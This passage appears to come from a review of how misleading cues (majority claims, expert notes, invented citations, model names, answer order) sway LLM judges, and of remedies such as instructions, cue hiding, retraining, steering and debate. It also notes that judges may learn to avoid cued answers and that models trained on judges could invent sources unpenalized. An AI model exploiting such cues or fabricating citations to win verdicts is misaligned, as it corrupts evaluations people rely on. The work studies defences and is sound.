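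Part of the gain could come from judges calling more ties. Most pairs were paraphrases, so a tie was usually the right verdict. Without labels, judges giving a direct verdict almost never called a tie, while judges using the protocol did so for 82 to 94% of pairs. A judge that calls nearly everything a tie has few preferences to change. But judges that considered the criteria first also called ties in 71 to 84% of unlabelled pairs and still revised about 80% of their verdicts, so ties can't be the whole explanation.

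These results also don't show whether the protocol makes a judge worse at recognizing a better summary when there is one. Tapwal and colleagues tested only source labels and style, not citations or majorities. The judge still sees the labels while it writes its notes, so a label could influence which passages it quotes.

Collecting evidence isn't enough by itself. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, a false expert note sometimes overturned a correct verdict by a Claude judge. In 67 to 75% of those cases, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words, and then sided with the expert anyway. These judges were slightly more likely to give in when they investigated for longer. Proof-Before-Preference also requires the verdict to follow from the scores, which leaves less room to override the evidence. Running the protocol on the same judges with the same expert note would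 show whether this rule makes the difference.

### Asking a model to spot the cue

Ye and colleagues recommend adding protective phrases to a judge's prompt, such as an instruction to ignore who wrote the answer, but they didn't measure their effect. They did test a detection step, in which a model checks the material for biasing information before judging begins.

| Cue | GPT-4-Turbo: identified | nothing found | Claude-3.5: identified | nothing found |
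|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 84% | 14% | 84% | 0% |
| Majority | 100% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Model names | 48% | 34% | 96% | 0% |

Both models recognized majority cues almost every time and authority cues in 84% of cases. GPT-4-Turbo missed about half of the name cues. It reported no bias in a third of the name-cue cases and gave some other response that didn't identify the cue in 18%.

Claude-3.5 never reported finding nothing. This is ideal only if every prompt contains a cue, because a model that always finds something will also flag clean prompts. The published table has no figures for prompts without a cue. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts contain an authority cue, and the detector catches 84% of them but also flags 10% of the clean ones. It would flag 42 prompts correctly and 95 wrongly, so fewer than a third of its flags would be right.

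A judge that can recognize a cue may still be swayed by it. Claude-3.5 identified 92% of the majority cues when asked to look for them, but in ordinary judging prompts, majorities changed its verdicts more than those of any other judge in CALM. GPT-4-Turbo identified all of them, and majorities changed many of its verdicts too. Nobody has reported whether these judges would resist majorities if they had to name the cue before giving a verdict. For now, detection helps mainly if the developer acts on the result, for example by removing the cue.

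### Do the judges of 2026 ignore names because the prompt tells them to?

In the October 2026 repeat of CALM, false model names hardly affected the five new language models, whose prompt told them not to favour names. This does not show that the instruction worked, because Lukassen and colleagues gave it to all fifteen judges. The instruction also covered the order and length of the answers. The table compares the excess (in 100) for two things the prompt told judges to ignore with the excess for a majority claim.

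| Judges | Order (instruction) | Model names (instruction) | Majority (no instruction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | 10 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| Five language models of 2026 | at most 6 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Eight typed decision models | up to 24 | up to 21 | 3 to 27 |

The instruction alone doesn't prevent bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o received it and still changed many verdicts when the answers swapped places. All eight typed decision models count as biased by order, and three by names. Those models received the instruction as part of a question with two options, and their retraining may have made them less responsive to such wording. But GPT-4o is an ordinary language model that writes an explanation, and order swayed it too.

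The majority column suggests that the new language models may not need the instruction. They resisted majorities about as well as names, although the prompt contained no warning about majorities. Better training could account for both results.

Telling judges not to let length influence them also fell short. All five language models from 2026 shifted away from the better answer when it was padded with redundant sentences. This is weaker evidence that the instruction failed, because such padding does make an answer worse and a judge could reasonably penalize it.

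No run omitted the instruction, so its effect is unknown. It might be essential for one judge and irrelevant for another. A test would run each judge twice on the 439 original prompts and once on the 439 prompts with false names, all without the sentence about names. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues report, this would cost about $17 for all five language models. Adding a sentence about majorities or citations to the original prompt would test the opposite case in the same way.

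Developers can remove the effect of option order without relying on an instruction. If they ask a typed decision model in both orders and average the probabilities, the result can't depend on the order, but this takes twice as many model calls.

### Which cues have instructions neutralized?

The warning from Wang and colleagues comes closest to neutralizing a cue, which it does for majorities on one preference dataset and for experts on one factual dataset. The table lists each cue and the instruction or procedural change that researchers tried against it.

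| Cue | Instruction tried | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority claim, preference pairs | Warning | Accuracy 47% → 66% (64% without the cue) | Moderate: five judges, but one set and the cue only on the worse answer |
| Majority claim, preference pairs | Self-reflection | 47% → 57% | Moderate, same limits |
| Majority claim, preference pairs | Worked examples | 47% → 74% | Weak: judges may have learned to avoid the majority's choice |
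| Expert behind a wrong exam answer | Warning | 39% → 53% (55% without the cue) | Moderate on average, but DeepSeek-V3 hardly recovered |
| Expert behind a wrong exam answer | Self-reflection | 39% → 55% | Moderate, same limits as the warning |
| Expert behind a wrong exam answer | Worked examples | 39% → 51% | Weak: R1-70b lost accuracy, and judges may have learned to avoid the expert's choice |
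| False expert note on an agent's work | Light remedies | Fewer correct verdicts overturned, never none, and helpful corrections lost | Moderate |
| Invented citation, preference pairs | Warning | 64% → 66% (65% without the cue) | Very weak: the citation had done almost no damage |
| Invented citation, judges of 2026 | None | Unknown | None |
| Model names | Instruction to ignore names | Excess of 1 to 6 for the language models of 2026, up to 21 for typed decision models | Weak: no run without the instruction |
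| Source labels on summaries | Proof-Before-Preference | Revised verdicts 76–85% → 5–22% | Weak: five small judges, pairs of nearly equal summaries |
| Expert comment in code | Test cases first | Pull of 2.5 points → 2.3 | Weak: one judge, one language, lower accuracy |
| Beginner comment in code | Test cases first | Pull of 4 points → about zero | Weak, same limits |

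## Trials of hiding the cue, retraining the judge and using several judges

A developer who can't count on a judge to obey an instruction can hide the cue, retrain the judge or use several judges. Hiding the cue is the most reliable of these, but it doesn't work for a citation inside an answer.

### Hiding the cue

Model names, author notes, vote counts and earlier scores are all outside the answers, so a developer can delete them without changing the text the judge grades. In the experiments on majority claims, deleting the sentence about the 90% restores the original prompt, so the verdict can differ only by chance. Hiding such a cue completely therefore removes its effect, whichever answer it favoured, and this needs no experiment to confirm.

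It is hard to find and hide every copy of a cue. An answer taken from a forum may begin with "as a doctor", and its style may reveal who wrote it even after the name is removed. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models recognized and favoured their own outputs. Hiding cues also removes true information, since a developer who deletes every reviewer's note deletes the helpful ones too.

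Comments in code are a borderline case. A program runs the same without them, so a developer who only wants to know whether the code is correct can strip them automatically. But if the judge also grades readability, the comments are part of what it grades.

The same problem is harder to solve for citations, because the user may have asked for sources and a real, relevant source makes an answer more useful. If a developer strips all references, the judge cannot tell an answer with a real source from one with an invented source. A model trained on the judge's verdicts would then face no penalty for making sources up. The developer could instead check whether each source exists and supports the claim, and give the judge the result. None of the experiments covered here tried this.

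*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also separates cues inside the answer, such as citations, from cues outside it, such as majority claims, but treats both as irrelevant to quality. The two people who checked that the added cues had not changed which answer was better were told that the added feature "is never a reason to prefer a response", so their check can't show whether a citation is part of an answer's quality.

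### Retraining the judge on misleading answers

Zhou and colleagues retrained judges on pairs in which the worse answer has a misleading advantage. They covered twelve biases in four classes:

| Class | Biases | How they added the cue in training |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | length, citations, formatting, confident wording, flattery, emotional tone, needless detail | GPT-4o wrote a new worse answer with a subtle error and the cue |
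| Context | majority claims, a "wait, let me think" remark between the answers | they added text to the prompt |
| Presentation | order of the answers | they swapped the answers |
| Diversity | gender, race | GPT-4o wrote a new worse answer with the cue |

For a judge that writes out its reasoning, the training ran as follows:

1. Take a question with a preferred and a rejected answer from an existing preference dataset.
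2. Create misleading versions of the pair as in the table.
3. Have GPT-4o check that the preferred answer is still better. This removed 11.9% of the new examples.
4. Show the judge 100 examples per bias with reasoning written by GPT-4o, so that it learns the format.
5. Train it by reinforcement learning. The judge writes four verdicts per prompt and receives 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.5 if the format is wrong. Verdicts that earn more than the others in their group become more likely.

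Reward models, which give each answer a score without writing anything, need a different training signal. If s⁺ is the score of the preferred answer, s⁻ that of the ordinary rejected answer and s̃ that of each misleading one, training minimizes this loss:

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σ exp(s̃/τ)) ]

The constant τ was 0.5. If the preferred answer scores 1 and the ordinary rejected answer scores 0, the loss is 0.13, and the model has little left to learn from this pair. Adding a wrong answer with an invented citation that also scores 1 raises the loss to 0.76, and training pushes its score and the preferred answer's score apart.

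### What the retrained judges learned

The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong when the cue is added. Unlike the excess, it doesn't subtract changes due to chance. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For comparison, the middle column shows a judge that had the same training without the misleading pairs. The last four rows are general benchmarks for judges, where a verdict counts as correct only if it is right with the answers in both orders.

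| Measure | Untrained | Trained without misleading pairs | Trained with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without cues | 71.8% | 73.1% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy with cues | 61.4% | 64.9% | 77.4% |
| Correct verdicts overturned | 26.9% | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| RewardBench | 68.3% | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| JudgeBench | 37.1% | 53.4% | 49.7% |
| RMB | 59.3% | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| RM-Bench | 45.8% | 61.8% | 59.3% |

After ordinary training, the cues overturned fewer of the judge's correct verdicts, and adding misleading pairs halved the remaining rate. The misleading pairs also lowered the judge's scores on each of the four benchmarks by 0.7 to 3.7 points, so Zhou and colleagues' claim that the training doesn't reduce general ability holds only in comparison with the untrained model. These results come from training with one misleading pair for every four ordinary ones. With equal numbers, the judge was no more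 robust, and its RMB score fell to 53.2%.

The judge's accuracy with cues is suspiciously high, because adding the cues raised it by 5 points instead of leaving it unchanged. Out of 100 pairs, the cues reversed about 8 of its 72 correct verdicts and corrected about 13 of its 28 wrong ones. The retrained reward models' accuracy also rose with the cues, by 5 and 6.5 points.

The likely reason is that the added citation or majority claim always supported the worse answer in training. A judge could earn the reward by avoiding whichever answer had the cue, as judges may have learned to do from Wang and colleagues' worked examples. The test also put these cues on the worse answer, so it can't detect this habit. Training on pairs where the cue supports each answer equally often would remove the incentive. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), which Zhou and colleagues cite, uses reinforcement learning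 with the same aim of keeping the cue from predicting the right verdict.

Zhou and colleagues combine all the biases into one rate after training, so it is unknown how much the retraining helps against citations or majority claims in particular. Before training, invented citations overturned 21% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct verdicts, and majority claims overturned 31%. Majority claims make up about a ninth of the test. If their rate had stayed at 31%, they would contribute 3.4 points to the combined 10.8%, so the combined rate is compatible with no improvement on them. Results from the reward models don't settle this either, because those models score one answer at a time and never receive a claim that compares two.

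Fine-tuning a model to be a judge doesn't protect it by itself. Zhou and colleagues also tested four judges that other developers had fine-tuned. Invented citations overturned 22% to 62.5% of their correct verdicts, compared with 3% to 28% for seven general-purpose models.

### Steering a model away from deference to experts

A developer can change a model's activations while it runs, without retraining it. Mammen and colleagues tried this to reduce deference to wrong answers endorsed by a physician. They found a direction by comparing activations for the same kind of correct answer written in a professor's style and in a high schooler's style, then subtracted it in roughly the middle third of the model's layers. None of these answers mentioned a job title, so any effect on deference to a physician suggests that the models represent expert style and expert titles in a similar way.

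On one set of medical exam questions, a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer cut the accuracy of Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, from 41% to 15%. Steering moved the tested models' accuracy back towards its level without an endorsement, but Mammen and colleagues show this recovery only in a chart, without percentages. They conclude that steering "neutralizes the bias", but the remaining loss could still be sizeable.

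They report no results for steered models when the physician is right or when nobody endorses an answer. A steered model would probably also lose much of the benefit of correct endorsements. Because the direction comes from writing style, subtracting it might make a judge give lower scores to answers by real experts, who naturally write in an expert's style. Tests on exam questions can't show whether this happens.

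### Debate and meta-judges

Some developers use several judges in the hope that they will correct each other. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two such arrangements on 439 pairs from CALM and 480 from another benchmark, MT-Bench. All the models in both arrangements saw the cue. In a debate, a judge scores both answers, a critic whose prompt encourages disagreement attacks the verdict, and the judge may revise it over three rounds. With a meta-judge, several models judge independently, and another model either selects the best of their verdicts or writes its own.

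The table averages the robustness rates on the CALM pairs over nine combinations of judge and critic.

| Change to the prompt | Before the debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority claim | 72% | 67% | 67% |
| Answers swapped | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| One answer padded | 75% | 66% | 66% |
| Judge told to reason first | 84% | 73% | 73% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. Debate clearly doesn't reduce the effect of a majority claim, since the robustness rate fell after the first round in all nine combinations. But the largest drop came from telling the judge to reason first, which isn't a misleading cue. A critic who is supposed to disagree probably makes every verdict less stable, with or without a cue. The paper's main results don't include a consistency rate, so they can't separate this general instability from amplified bias.

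Meta-judges changed little. These are the robustness rates under a majority claim on the CALM pairs, with all four models contributing verdicts:

| Meta-judge | Same model judging alone | Selects a verdict | Writes its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 74.0% | 71.5% | 75.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.8% | 75.4% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.8% | 63.8% | 69.2% |

Differences of one or two points could be due to chance, so they don't show that a meta-judge protects against majority claims.

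An experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that debating with a critic can help a judge resist a bias if the critic is immune to it. They modified a critic so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it. When GPT-4o mini debated with this critic, its robustness to swapped answers rose from 79% alone to 82% after three rounds, whereas an ordinary critic had lowered it to about 70%. A developer can make a critic immune to a majority claim by not showing it the claim, but it would be simpler to hide the claim from the judge as well.

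### Why extra votes add little

A majority vote is more accurate than a single judge if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. If all five are always right or wrong together, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured where real judges fall between these extremes. Their error correlation ρ is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. To predict a jury's accuracy, they let the chance of a correct vote, q, vary from question to question around the average accuracy p:

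q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), with s = 1/ρ − 1

When ρ is high, s is close to zero and q is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the judges all get a question right or all get it wrong. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.7, five votes raise accuracy only to about 71%.

On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult pairs, juries of repeated votes from one Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote and 48.2% with five. The formula predicted the accuracy of these juries with a typical error of less than one point, whereas assuming independent votes gave an error of about eight points.

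High correlations are unsurprising when one model votes several times. Repeated votes can average out random variation in a judge's decisions, but not the effect of a cue that pulls the judge the same way each time. Yang and colleagues also combined different model families, and these juries did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent. The researchers didn't test citations or majority claims.

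Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 repeat suggests that the judges in a mixed panel would share faults under those cues too. They fitted a statistical model to estimate how easily verdicts on each prompt change, separately for the language models of 2026 and the typed decision models. The two sets of estimates correlate at 0.95, so a prompt that sways one kind of judge tends to sway the other. They also cite *JEV vs. LLMs as rubric judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which found that language model judges repeated about 96% of the wrong verdicts that the typed decision model Jev gave most confidently.

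The correlation concerns which prompts are vulnerable. Judges can still differ in how often they change their verdicts, because prompts account for about 40% of the variation in changed verdicts. A panel could therefore help against majority claims if most of its members resisted them as well as GPT-6.1 Sol does. It would help much less against an invented citation attached to the better answer, because all five language models of 2026 often switched away from that answer.

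### Sending doubtful verdicts to a second judge

*JEV-as-a-judge* (2026) proposes that developers accept the high-confidence verdicts of typed decision models, which are cheap and return a probability, and pay for a second judge only on the rest. At the median price ratio of 37 to 1, sending every fifth verdict to a language model would cost 8.4 times as much as using the typed decision model alone, but less than a quarter as much as using the language model for everything.

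In most of their tests, Lukassen and colleagues found that cues rarely changed confident verdicts but changed 30% of those given with a probability below 0.6. Each additional 0.1 of probability roughly halved the odds of a change.

However, these probabilities come from the original prompt, without the cue. In real use, the judge may get only the prompt with the cue, which can make a doubtful verdict look confident. Suppose Clef gives the better answer a probability of 0.55. A developer who sends verdicts below 0.6 for a second opinion would catch this one. But if a majority claim shifts the probability toward the worse answer by 0.26, Clef's average, the worse answer wins with 0.71 and the developer accepts it.

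A citation on the better answer defeats this arrangement more directly, because it also changes confident verdicts, which the second judge never sees. Having a 2026 language model judge these pairs would probably make the results worse anyway, because those models switch away from the cited answer even more often.

The second judge is therefore more useful if it receives different information. It can read the prompt with majority claims and names removed. For citations, it could be a person or a program that looks up the source.
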